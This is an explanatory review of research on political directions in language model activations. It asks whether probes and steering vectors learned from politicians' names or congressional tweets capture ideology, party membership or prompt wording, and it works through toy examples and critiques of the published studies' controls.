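# Do political directions in language models track ideology or prompt wording?

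## What a political direction is and how wording gets into it

Researchers have begun to look inside language models for what distinguishes liberal texts from conservative ones. They usually look for a direction, which is a line through the space of the model's internal numbers along which texts run from liberal to conservative. Researchers can use it to score a text, track a model's slant word by word as it writes, or push the model toward one side without retraining it. But besides their politics, liberal and conservative texts in almost any collection also differ in the people they mention, the words they use and their tone, and a direction that separates them may depend on any of these differences.

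### From text to a direction

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using tweets by members of the US Congress. This model has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a tweet of forty tokens produces 1,280 activations. Researchers often keep only the activation at the last token, because it is computed from the whole text.

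Each layer also contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The output of a head is a shorter vector that can serve the same purpose. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted a model for a statement by a named US politician and recorded the output of every head (1,024 in Llama-2-7b-chat).

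A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a label from an activation. Kim and colleagues used the politician's DW-NOMINATE score as the label, an estimate from roll-call votes that runs from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative). A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector, which is the direction. A new text's score is the dot product of its activation and the direction. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which reuses Tam's direction, reports average scores of −0.086 for Democratic tweets and 0.080 for Republican tweets, with standard deviations of 0.073 and 0.097, so the two groups differ on average, but their scores overlap.

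An even simpler method, the difference in means, subtracts the average activation of the Democratic tweets from that of the Republican tweets and uses the resulting vector as the direction. Researchers can also steer a model with either kind of direction by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model generates text. When Kim and colleagues steered models with their probes' weights, essays on issues such as immigration became more conservative as the multiple grew.

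The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen item of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen item of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. Tam's probe reached 0.945 at layer 18, so a random Republican tweet scores higher than a random Democratic tweet about 94.5% of the time. AUC measures only how well the scores order the tweets, so a probe that ordered them by tax policy and one that ordered them by hashtags could have the same AUC.

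### Stance, ideology, party and wording

"Political" covers several properties that tend to occur together in American data. A stance is a position on one issue, such as support for a $15 minimum wage. An ideology is a pattern of stances across issues, such as liberalism or conservatism. Partisanship is belonging to a party or siding with it. In the 2019–2021 Senate, Joe Manchin of West Virginia was a Democrat with a voting record near the middle of the liberal–conservative scale, so accurate probes for party and for voting record would have to place him differently.

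Cases like his are rare. According to research on "partisan sorting" cited by Kim and colleagues, party identity and policy preferences in the United States have come to align along a single left–right axis. The closer that alignment, the fewer items in a data set can show whether a direction follows ideology or party.

Wording is any aspect of a text's phrasing that can change without changing its stance, including vocabulary, template, the polarity of a question, and the format of an answer. Register is the part of wording that concerns tone and style. "Congress should repeal the estate tax" and "It's high time we scrapped this rotten tax on grieving families" express the same stance in different registers.

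How a data set is labelled determines which of these improves a probe's accuracy. Tam labelled 190,491 tweets by their authors' party. Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, regularly tweets "Happy Festivus" in December, and these tweets are labelled Republican although they express no political position. Classifying such tweets correctly raises a probe's accuracy, but a probe can't use political stance to do this.

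### What else may separate the two sides

Names and party labels are the most obvious shortcut. Kim and colleagues used prompts that contained little more than a politician's name, and they themselves raised the concern that the models might have memorised published DW-NOMINATE scores. Tweets and speeches also contain names, including those of the writer's allies, opponents and committee chair.

Topic vocabulary is a less obvious influence. If the conservative items in a collection are more often about the border and the liberal ones about the climate, the words for those topics separate the two groups even when no item takes a side. Surface words can strongly affect activations, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* when they gave LLaMA-2 models simple true and false statements. For statements comparing two numbers, the largest pattern of variation in the 7-billion-parameter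 model grouped them by surface features such as the presence of the token "eighty", though the 13-billion-parameter model did separate true statements from false ones. When they read the activation at the last word of each statement, those ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether they were true or false.

Register may enter the same way, and Tam's steered completions did shift in register as well as in stance.

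Agreeing with a questionnaire item can be the liberal answer (the government should guarantee health care) or the conservative one (taxes are too high). If most items are liberal propositions, a direction fitted to the liberal answers may encode agreement instead of ideology. The closest evidence again concerns truth. For plain statements about which country a city is in, Marks and Tegmark found that truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the statement. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely next word after "Paris is not in". In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for negated statements was opposite to the one for plain statements in early layers, then at right angles to it, and aligned with it only in later layers. A direction fitted only to plain statements could therefore fail, or even reverse,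 on negated ones, depending on the layer.

One remedy is to include polarity as a separate variable. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a truth direction obtained by regressing activations on whether a statement is true and whether it is affirmative or negated, then keeping only the truth component. A political version would regress activations on stance and on whether the answer is "agree" or "disagree". This requires data in which each stance appears with both answers.

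The prompt template and answer format can change a direction considerably. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed difference-in-means directions for Llama-2-7B-chat from 36 multiple-choice data sets, some of them on political attitudes, under seven kinds of prompt. The prompts differed in whether they contained an instruction, five worked examples, or the answer itself. Directions from the same items under different prompts had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Sampling noise does not explain these differences, because redrawing the items under one prompt gave cosines above 0.99 once Braun and colleagues used 200 or more.

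The seven kinds of direction still steered about equally well on average. Two "political" directions from different studies may therefore look unrelated only because the studies used different prompt templates, and similar steering results do not show that the directions are the same.

In multiple-choice data, the letter of the answer can also get into the direction. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised whether A or B stood for the behaviour they wanted, and did the same with "Yes" and "No". Randomising keeps the letters out of the average direction, but the models were still easier to steer toward the behaviour when it was under one particular letter or word. In many data sets this accounted for much of the variation between items, and the letter that made steering easier changed from one data set to the next.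 Steering can also change the answer's position: *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) describes vectors that move the correct option from A to B in the quiz questions a small Llama model writes.

The same factors also affect measurements taken from a model's answers, without a probe. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that prompt wording, language, answer format and the way questions were asked could all change a model's position on the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that assigns economic and social coordinates. It concluded that running the test once gives an unreliable estimate of that position.

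### Wording that is itself political

Some wording is evidence about the writer's politics, although the discussion so far has treated all of it as a contaminant. "Death tax" and "estate tax" name the same American levy, and opponents of the levy favour "death tax". The choice between them is wording by the definition above, since a writer can defend the tax using either term. But a reader who sees "death tax" has good reason to think it more likely that a conservative wrote the text. For the same reason, a language model can predict the next words better by giving conservative arguments a higher probability after that phrase.

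Models do respond to such terms. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) asked language models matched questions, worded once in each side's vocabulary, and the models' answers moved toward the side whose vocabulary the question used. This happened in both multiple-choice and open answers, and for some models and formats it reversed the position the model supported. The paper calls this sensitivity to loaded wording. Its word pairs are not neutral synonyms, so it would be wrong to fault a model for treating them as different.

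So whether a direction should respond to "death tax" depends on what the researcher wants to measure. A researcher who wants to know whether the model represents a position on the tax should make "death tax" and "estate tax" equally common on both sides, though this discards some real information about ideology. Someone who wants to measure slant as readers encounter it should perhaps leave the terms as they are. Researchers can't use a statistical control to decide between these approaches, because the term and the ideology occur together in actual speech.

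### A worked example

How much damage a correlated wording can do is easiest to see in a model small enough to solve by hand. The example is this reference's own, and its numbers come from no study. Let an activation be

h = s·a + w·b + noise

Here s is the stance, +1 for conservative and −1 for liberal, and w is the wording, +1 for typically conservative phrasing and −1 for typically liberal. The vectors a and b are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 2, so wording moves the activation twice as far as stance does. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Half the items are conservative, and wording matches stance in 90% of items on each side.

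Among conservative items, w averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so their mean activation is a + 0.8b. The liberal mean is the negative of this, so the difference in means points along a + 0.8b, a vector of length √(1² + 1.6²) ≈ 1.89. This direction is meant to capture stance, but it mostly captures wording, because its cosine with the stance direction is 1/1.89 ≈ 0.53 and its cosine with the wording direction is 1.6/1.89 ≈ 0.85.

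The direction a + 0.8b classifies 90% of items correctly, even though its score depends more on wording than on stance. The dot product of an activation with this direction is s + 3.2w, where s is stance and w is wording, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.89. When wording and stance agree, the expected score is 4.2 on the correct side of zero, and about 99% of items are classified correctly. When they disagree, the expected score is 2.2 on the wrong side, and only about 12% are classified correctly. Overall accuracy remains high because disagreement is rare.

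Fisher's linear discriminant does somewhat better. It picks the direction that maximises the variance between the classes relative to the variance within them, and its formula is

Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means and Σ is the covariance within the classes. In the example the variance within a class is 1 along a. Along b it is 1 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.44, because some items of each stance use the other side's wording. Dividing each part of the mean difference by its variance leaves 1 along a and 1.6/2.44 ≈ 0.66 along b. Overall accuracy rises to 92%, and accuracy on the disagreeing items to 40%, which is still worse than a coin.

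If the wording is balanced, so that half the items for each stance use one phrasing and half use the other, the wording term averages to zero in both classes and both methods return the direction a. The score is then s plus noise of standard deviation 1, which puts 84% of items on the correct side whatever their wording. The table shows results for each direction on the original 90/10 data and, for comparison, for a direction that contains only wording.

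| Direction | Cosine with stance | All items | Wording agrees with stance | Wording disagrees | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.53 | 90% | 99% | 12% | 0.95 |
| Fisher's discriminant | 0.84 | 92% | 97% | 40% | 0.97 |
| Wording only (b) | 0 | 88% | 98% | 2% | 0.90 |
| From balanced data (a) | 1 | 84% | 84% | 84% | 0.92 |

Of the four directions, the one that tracks only stance has the lowest accuracy, four points below the direction that contains no stance. A good control can thus lower the headline score, so a fall in accuracy from 92% to 84% after balancing the wording does not show that the balancing did harm. The relevant column is the one for items where wording and stance disagree.

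If wording matches stance in every item, that column is empty. The discriminant then has no variation in wording to use, so it reduces to the difference in means, a + b, which has a cosine to stance of 0.45. It scores 99% on its own data but would score 9% on items where wording and stance disagree. Changing the fitting method can't fix this, because the data contain nothing that distinguishes stance from wording. Crossed designs, in which each stance appears equally often in each wording, supply the missing items.

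### Difference in means or discriminant

The discriminant did better in the example because the wording was correlated with the label. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where it does worse, in which a second feature varies independently of the label but its direction in activation space is not perpendicular to the direction of interest. Averaging removes the second feature, so the difference in means points exactly along the direction of interest. A discriminant, or the logistic regression that most probes use, tilts away from the second feature because doing so improves classification.

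Balanced data give a clean direction for stance, but a text's score on that direction can still depend on wording. In the toy example, if wording stays balanced but b is at 60 degrees to a, the difference in means is still a, the stance direction. It classifies only 74% of items correctly, with 98% correct where wording agrees with stance and 50% where it disagrees, because a change along b now moves an activation partly along a. The discriminant becomes a − 0.2b and classifies 81% correctly, but it is less closely aligned with stance, with a cosine of 0.92.

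The evidence on steering favours the difference in means, although none of it is political. Marks and Tegmark added directions to the activations of true and false statements and measured how far the model's output moved between "true" and "false", where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete switch. In LLaMA-2-13B, with directions computed from statements about cities, the difference in means scored 0.77 for turning false into true and 0.90 for the reverse. Logistic regression classified statements with very similar accuracy but scored only 0.13 and 0.19. The advantage largely disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter model.

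Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, filled in the ground between the two methods. They added a constant λ to every variance in Fisher's formula:

(Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

A small λ gives a direction close to the discriminant, and a very large one gives the difference in means. They tested this family on truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and compared steering effects at equal disturbance to unrelated text. A moderate λ gave the best detector, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. The best direction for steering was at or nearer the difference in means in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept they tested. On truthfulness, the best detector moved the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows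 that in theory the gap can be so large that the direction that represents a feature is almost perpendicular to the direction that reads it out, unless both vectors have lengths near 1.

The choice of method for computing a direction matters less when the classes are easy to separate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared directions from logistic regression and the difference in means. For compassion, the cosine similarity between them was 0.98 in one model and 0.99 in another. For honesty in Qwen, where the positive and negative examples overlapped more, it was 0.80.

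Political text seems to be one of the harder cases. At layer 18, Tam's logistic probe had an AUC of 0.945, while the difference in means on the same tweets had an AUC of only 0.715. The gap may mean that partisanship occupies more than one dimension in the model, as Tam infers, but it is weak evidence for this. Sadeghi and Becker found gaps of similar size for sentiment and truthfulness, and Fisher's formula produces a gap whenever the items in a class vary a lot along the line between the means. Tweets by members of one party surely vary that much, since they range from tax policy to Festivus. The gap also doesn't show how much of either direction is wording.

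A direction can steer well even if it mixes ideology with wording. In the 90/10 example, adding the whole difference in means to a liberal item moves it all the way to the conservative stance and 80% of the way to conservative wording. If a real model behaved this way, steering would change its output's position as intended, but also much of its vocabulary and tone.

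## Learning the direction from politicians' names

The simplest way to keep wording out of a direction is to give the model the same words every time, as Kim and colleagues did with a single template. It asks for a statement by a named "politician in the United States" and starts the model's reply with "In 2019, [NAME] said that". Only the name changes between prompts, and the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written any of the statement. Liberal and conservative items therefore can't differ in vocabulary, tone or topic.

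The 552 prompts cover the president and everyone who sat in the 116th Congress (2019–2021), including non-voting delegates and mid-term replacements. Kim and colleagues chose this Congress because it ended before September 2022, the cutoff for the Llama-2 models' training data.

When every prompt uses the same template, only the politician's name differs. If a probe can tell Elizabeth Warren from Mike Lee, it must be using something the model has stored about them or can infer from their names. That could be their ideology or their party.

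### What DW-NOMINATE measures

*Measurement in the Age of LLMs* (O'Hagan and Schein, 2023) describes the family of models behind DW-NOMINATE scores. In these models, every legislator and bill has a position in a two-dimensional space, and the chance of a "yea" depends on the distance between them. The estimated positions are those that best reproduce the voting record. Political scientists usually read the first dimension as the liberal–conservative scale. In a talk on their paper, Kim and colleagues cited an estimate that this dimension explains 83% of the variation in congressional voting.

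Unlike a party label, a continuous score distinguishes Susan Collins from Mike Lee, who are both Republicans. But DW-NOMINATE scores are based on voting records, which can differ from reputations. In *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5 which senator was more conservative in each of the 5,151 possible pairs from the 116th Congress, and built a scale from the answers. Mitch McConnell was the second most conservative senator on that scale and the 38th on DW-NOMINATE. DW-NOMINATE also places Bernie Sanders nearer the centre than his reputation would, because he sometimes votes against the Democrats. Language models learn mostly from what people write about politicians, so even a direction that perfectly matched reputed ideology would not match some DW-NOMINATE scores.

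A bigger difficulty is that, as Wu and colleagues point out, every Democratic senator in that Congress has a more liberal DW-NOMINATE score than every Republican. A probe that detects only a senator's party can therefore predict a good deal about the score.

### The probes and their label controls

Kim and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each attention head of three models with 7 billion parameters: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b. They used ridge regression, which chooses the weights θ that minimise

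Σ(y − θ·x)² + λ‖θ‖²

where y is a lawmaker's score, x is the head's activation and λ is a penalty on large weights, which they set to 1. Some penalty is needed because each head outputs 128 numbers and each training set held only 276 lawmakers. They split the lawmakers randomly into two halves, trained on one and tested on the other, then swapped them. Their measure was the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the predicted scores with the order of the true ones.

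The best single heads reached 0.854 in Llama-2, 0.846 in Mistral and 0.861 in Vicuna. Averaging the predictions of the 32 best heads raised these figures to 0.870, 0.864 and 0.885. Most of the accurate heads were in the middle layers. Replacing the linear probes with small neural networks, which can fit curved relationships, helped very little, with scores of 0.855, 0.838 and 0.872. Kim and colleagues take this as support for a linear representation.

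A model has over a thousand heads, and some might fit any label. To check, Kim and colleagues trained probes on three altered versions of the scores. When they shuffled the scores randomly among lawmakers, the correlation fell to about 0.15. It is probably above zero because they report the best of 1,024 heads, which would reach roughly that level by chance in samples of this size. When they replaced each score y with sin(10y), which rises and falls several times between −1 and 1, the best heads reached about 0.55. With y³, which keeps the lawmakers in the same order, they reached about 0.84 to 0.86, but the share of variance explained (R²) fell from about 0.82 to about 0.61.

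The shuffled labels show that the probes need a real link between names and scores, and that picking the best head inflates the results only slightly. They can't show whether that link is ideology or party, because shuffling destroys both. The other two controls test the shape of the relationship, but a probe that detected only party could produce a similar pattern. To illustrate this, the table uses an imaginary Congress, half Democrats and half Republicans. Democrats' scores are normally distributed around −0.45 and Republicans' around 0.45, both with a standard deviation of 0.15. These are round numbers chosen for the example. The table gives the share of variance that party alone would explain in this Congress, next to the results for Llama-2.

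| Label | R² of Llama-2 probe | R² of party alone, imaginary Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Cube of the score | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Sine of ten times the score | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Shuffled score | 0.02 | 0 |

Cubing lowers the figure because it stretches the differences among members of the same party, which party membership can't predict. Party membership still partly predicts the sine label because the typical Democrat and the typical Republican get opposite values, about 0.98 and −0.98.

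### How far party alone would go

Politicians' names make their party easy to predict. *C-QUERI* (2025), a data set of questions from congressional hearings, includes a test in which BERT, an older language model, predicted the questioner's party. BERT was right 92% of the time with speakers' names left in and 59% of the time with them removed, which was 8 points better than always guessing the larger party.

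How high a Spearman correlation could a predictor reach if it knew only party? Suppose a fraction p of the n lawmakers belong to the more liberal party, the parties do not overlap, and the predictor gives everyone in a party the same score. Rank all lawmakers from most liberal to most conservative. The average rank is about pn/2 in the liberal party and (1 + p)n/2 in the other, a gap of n/2 whatever the value of p. With party coded as 0 or 1, the covariance between party and rank is p(1 − p) × n/2. The standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)) for party and n/√12 for rank. Dividing the covariance by both gives

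ρ = √(3p(1 − p))

For two equal parties this is √0.75, or about 0.866, and for a 45–55 split it is 0.862. The probes' correlations fall on both sides of this value, ranging from 0.846 for the weakest single head to 0.885 for the strongest ensemble. A correlation of 0.87 therefore does not prove that there is a finely graded ideological scale, because a measure with only two values can reach it.

It would also be a mistake to conclude that the probes know only party. A probe gives every lawmaker a slightly different score, and the Spearman correlation counts the order of lawmakers within each party as well. If that order were random, the correlation for two equal parties would drop to 3p(1 − p) = 0.75, however small the differences between the scores. More generally, if the probe separates two equal parties perfectly, then

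ρ = 0.75 + 0.25r

where r is the average rank correlation within the parties. Llama-2's 0.854 then implies an r of about 0.42, and the Vicuna ensemble's 0.885 an r of about 0.54. If a probe puts some lawmakers on the wrong side, it must order the rest of each party better than this to reach the same total. So the published figures suggest that the probes also order lawmakers moderately well within parties.

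This is only an estimate, and it can't show whether the ordering is equally good in both parties. Kim and colleagues do not report correlations within each party, in the paper or its appendices, nor do they report a baseline that uses only party membership. Both would be easy to compute, since party membership is public.

Wu and colleagues' ChatGPT scale correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.967 across all senators, but at 0.838 among Democrats and only 0.649 among Republicans, so a high overall correlation can coexist with a much weaker one within a party. These are correlations of scores rather than ranks, and the prompts stated each senator's party. Using the same method on specific issues, they also found differences that a single scale would miss. When they asked about gun control, Sanders moved to the middle of the Democratic senators, and when they asked about abortion, Collins and Lisa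 Murkowski landed among the Democrats. This shows that at least one large model stored much more about politicians than their party affiliation.

A good correlation within parties would rule out party as the whole explanation, but it would not show that the direction responds to the position a text takes. Democrats from conservative states tend to vote more moderately, for example, so a probe could order them partly by home state.

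### From lawmakers to news outlets

To address the concern about memorised scores, Kim and colleagues applied the probes, without retraining, to things other than lawmakers. Their most systematic test used 400 popular US news outlets. They asked each model for a statement from a US news source and began its reply with "[OUTLET] reported that". They then compared the probes' predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which scores outlets from left to right by having politically balanced groups of at least three analysts rate individual articles. Predictions from the 32 heads that best predicted lawmakers' scores had Spearman correlations with these ratings of 0.798 in Llama-2, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna.

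Outlets have no DW-NOMINATE scores, so the probes can't simply be retrieving memorised ones. Outlets also don't formally belong to a party. But the test only replaces one set of names with another in a very similar template, and the prompts include nothing that the outlets published. A direction that encoded which party a name is associated with would also separate Fox News from MSNBC.

*Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026) describes a regression that predicts legislators' DW-NOMINATE scores from the two-word phrases in their speeches. It reached a correlation of 0.849 on held-out congressional data, but only 0.225 on television news segments that people had labelled. The activation probes scored higher, at 0.72 to 0.80, but their task was easier in one respect, because an outlet's name carries its reputation. A fair comparison would apply the probes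 to the text of the same segments, with names removed.

Kim and colleagues also tested the Llama-2 probes on 411 political parties outside the United States, using left–right scores from the Manifesto Project. The correlation was 0.531 overall, but it ranged from 0.920 in New Zealand, 0.916 in Australia and 0.845 in the United Kingdom to weak or negative in some other countries. The national figures are very uncertain because most countries have only a few parties. Still, the overall correlation shows that the direction isn't limited to Democrats and Republicans, although it fits the politics of English-speaking countries best.

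### Reading essays token by token

The essay test addresses the question more directly, because the essays need not mention any politician. Kim and colleagues had the models write about issues such as immigration and abortion and applied the probes to each token as it was generated. They reasoned that a probe that had only learned to match names with scores should give meaningless readings here. In the examples they show, the readings make sense. The probe on one Mistral head gave liberal scores where the model wrote that immigration "can bring many benefits" and conservative scores where it wrote that immigration could cause problems. It also scored a woman's right to decide about her own body as liberal and a description of abortion as ending a human life as conservative.

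These examples are good evidence that the direction captures more than a list of politicians, but weaker evidence that it tracks stance, because each stance comes with its own vocabulary. In the immigration essay, the liberal passage is also the positive one, so a direction for approval and disapproval would colour it the same way. A liberal passage criticising a border wall would help separate stance from tone, because its tone would be negative. Kim and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate the method and leave systematic evaluation to future work.

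The zero point of the scale is also doubtful on this kind of text. Across 90 essays per model, written without political instructions, the average reading was slightly conservative (0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama-2 and 0.048 for Vicuna). In the steering experiment, however, a separate judge rated the same models' unsteered statements as leaning liberal. The difference in prompts may explain some of this, but the probes learned their scale from the last token of a name prompt, so zero may not mean "centrist" in the middle of an essay. Differences between passages are probably more trustworthy than the absolute values.

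A model can also score a politician's name differently from that politician's writing. O'Hagan and Schein asked GPT-3.5 to score senators by name and then score tweets by the same senators. The two sets of scores agreed closely for Democrats, but for Republicans they agreed only after the prompt encouraged the model to show its reasoning before scoring.

Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, applied probes trained on politicians' names to other tasks, including bias detection. The probes transferred widely, which Zhang interprets as a sign that models fuse party, identity and ideology into one direction. Zhang also concedes that the design can't fully separate ideology from cues about politicians. If models do fuse the three, researchers can't separate them by analyzing names alone and need texts in which party and position don't match.

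### Steering with the name direction

To steer the models, Kim and colleagues changed the output of the most predictive heads at every token the model generated:

x′ = x + α·σ·θ

Here θ contains the probe's weights, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations, and α sets the strength, with negative values pushing towards liberal text. Three models each wrote one short essay for every combination of nine issues, seven values of α from −30 to 30, and six choices for the number of heads, which gave 1,134 essays. Each essay began "Regarding [ISSUE], I believe that". When α was below −30 or above 30, fewer than 40% of the texts were coherent.

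GPT-4o rated the essays on a seven-point scale. As a check, ten people (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) rated 21 of the Llama-2 essays, and their average ratings agreed closely with GPT-4o's (intraclass correlation 0.91). The rating prompt in the appendix gives 7 to the most liberal text, but the results treat high ratings as conservative, so Kim and colleagues either reversed the ratings or printed the wrong scale. Either way, the sample essays leave little doubt about the direction of the effect.

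With 64 or more heads steered, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 for Llama-2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion and least reliably on free speech and trust in science. Some outputs were muddled. For example, one Llama-2 statement on same-sex marriage, generated under conservative steering, supports everyone's right to marry a person of their choice and then defines marriage as between a man and a woman.

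On some issues, especially gun control and climate change, the models also wrote much longer essays when steered towards liberal positions. Kim and colleagues suggest this may be because the two sides argue differently. The direction could equally contain something unrelated to politics, or conservative steering might cut the essays short.

They also steered Llama-2 on the 2023 United Auto Workers strike and the ADVANCE Act, a law on nuclear energy, both of which came after its training data. The prompts supplied a neutral list of facts. The correlations were 0.470 for the strike and 0.479 for the law, with 21 essays on each. Under conservative steering, one answer on the strike was a single sentence calling it unnecessary. The liberal and conservative versions both supported the law, but for different reasons. The liberal one mentioned marginalised communities, and the conservative one warned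 against relying on Russia and China. The model can't have memorised opinions on these events, but it could have applied familiar partisan themes to the facts in the prompt, and a direction for party would encourage that as readily as one for ideology.

An attention head can contain information about a politician's side without being a useful place to change the model's position. In Llama-2, a head in layer 26 predicted lawmakers' scores with a correlation of 0.840, the seventh best of all 1,024 heads. Yet steering only the heads in layers 22 to 32 had no effect on slant (a correlation of −0.022, compared with 0.540 for the earlier layers).

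### The European Parliament and a spelling task

*Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026), a Brown University thesis, repeated the US experiment and extended it to 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. The members' left–right scores come from a method like DW-NOMINATE, applied to the Parliament's votes. The template stayed the same except for the year and the words "in the European Parliament".

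Nourji also ran a control that addresses the problem of names. It used the same US politicians and scores, but the prompt asked the model only to reverse the characters in the name, which requires no political knowledge. The table gives the Spearman correlation of the best head in each model.

| Condition | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
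| Three US Congresses, 1999–2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |
| US names, character reversal | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |

Most of the US correlation remains when the political prompt is replaced with a character-reversal task. The three correlations for that task are close to 0.75, the value a probe would reach if it separated the parties perfectly but ordered the members of each party at random. The most likely explanation is that the models retrieve a politician's party, or something close to it, whenever they read the name. The political template raises the correlation further, perhaps because it brings out party more clearly or adds information about differences within parties. Here too, correlations within each party would distinguish these possibilities.

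Some of the signal may come from how the names are spelled. First names often indicate gender and surnames ethnicity, and both traits are related to party in Congress. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Nourji reports a baseline that uses only the letters of a name.

The European correlations are much lower. The age of the data doesn't explain this, since results for the US Congresses from the same years are close to those for the recent one. Nourji suggests that models see less English text about European legislators, and that the European left–right scale may not match the American one. The European probes also generalised less well, with a gap between training and test correlations of 0.075 to 0.169, compared with 0.010 to 0.023 for the recent US Congress. Nationality may account for part of the remaining European correlation, because names often reveal it and the average positions of the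 15 national delegations may have differed.

To test whether the same heads matter in both settings, Nourji ranked all the heads in each model by how well they predicted US scores, ranked them again for European scores, and correlated the two rankings. The correlations were 0.85 for Llama-2, 0.92 for Llama-3.1 and 0.88 for Qwen. Correlations between the character-reversal control and the political conditions were only 0.48 to 0.62, and correlations stayed below 0.25 when the scores were shuffled. Nourji concludes that the models partly share a structure for political ideology across the two legislatures.

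The spelling task used as a control changes the template as well as removing the politics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of politics. The US and European prompts are nearly identical and both end in "said that", so the heads that rank highly in both could be the ones that carry any information about a named person to that position. Probing for a non-political fact, such as a legislator's year of birth, in the original template would test this. If the same heads ranked highest, the overlap would have little to do with ideology.

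The rankings of heads could match perfectly even if the directions differed. The same head could encode American ideology along one direction and European ideology along a perpendicular one, and still rank highly for both. Applying the weights learned from US lawmakers to the European names would settle whether the directions agree, but Nourji trained new probes for each legislature and compared only their performance.

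## Learning the direction from partisan text

A direction learned from politicians' names contains no partisan vocabulary because the prompts had none. Tam sees this as a weakness, since language models produce text and roll-call scores contain no information about how partisans talk. Training on tweets by members of Congress adds partisan language to the direction, along with everything else that differs between the two parties' tweets.

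### The tweets

The 190,491 tweets come from *PoliticalTweets*, a dataset that a user called Jacobvs posted on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. They date from September 2016 to February 2023, and each row gives the text, date, account and party. The dataset's description contains only a licence, so users can't tell how the tweets were chosen or cleaned.

The rows appear to come from at least two collections. Senators' tweets from 2021 are full length but are missing some numbers and apostrophes. For example, one by Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming contains the phrase "Nearly million heads of cattle". Tweets from 2022 by David Valadao, a Republican representative from California, keep their numbers and apostrophes, but the longer ones are cut off mid-sentence and end with an ellipsis and a link. If one party wrote more of the shortened tweets, a probe could gain accuracy by detecting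 the ellipsis. Tam doesn't report checking for this.

The party labels count Angus King, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, as a Democrat.

### What a high AUC can include

Tam first showed the model single tweets and asked for the author's party, which it named correctly 64.4% of the time. The probe at layer 18 did much better, with an AUC of 0.945 on the tweets it was fitted to and 0.935 in cross-validation. Tam concludes that the model encodes more partisan information than its answers show.

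The probe also had the advantage of training on a huge number of labelled tweets, so it could use patterns specific to this collection, while the model had to answer without examples. The two figures aren't on the same scale either, because a bias toward answering "Democrat" lowers accuracy but not AUC. Computing an AUC from the probability the model gives each answer would make the comparison fairer.

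Tam also argues that many tweets carry no partisan signal, and that these lower accuracy without penalising the probe, which scores them near the boundary. In fact they lower the AUC too, and the size of the effect provides a useful test. Suppose that a fraction q of each party's tweets take no political position, that they all score in the middle, and that the probe classifies the rest perfectly. A random Republican tweet then outscores a random Democratic one unless both are from the middle group, in which case the order is a coin toss. So

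AUC = 1 − q²/2

An AUC of 0.935 corresponds to q = 0.36, so if more than about 36% of the tweets take no position, the probe must be classifying some of them using cues other than a political position.

That share is plausible. Of 100 tweets by Valadao between August 2022 and January 2023, roughly half are holiday greetings, commemorations or reports of visits to schools and businesses. If the whole data set had the same mix, a probe that used only political positions could not score above 0.875. One congressman's tweets may not represent the data set, but hand-labelling a few hundred randomly chosen tweets would give a usable estimate of the share.

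A legislator's writing habits are one such means. Cross-validation here divides the data into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four. Tam does not mention keeping each legislator's tweets in the same part, although the account names would have made this easy. With a random division, nearly every legislator appears in both training and test data. Even if there were a thousand accounts, each would average 190 tweets, with about 152 of them in the training data each time.

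Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, writes "wk" for week and "cmte" for committee. Valadao refers constantly to the Central Valley. A probe that has learned these habits will correctly classify their remaining tweets as Republican, but the habits won't help it classify a Republican whose tweets it wasn't trained on. To measure how well the probe recognises partisanship in new legislators, Tam would have to test it on legislators whose tweets were all excluded from training.

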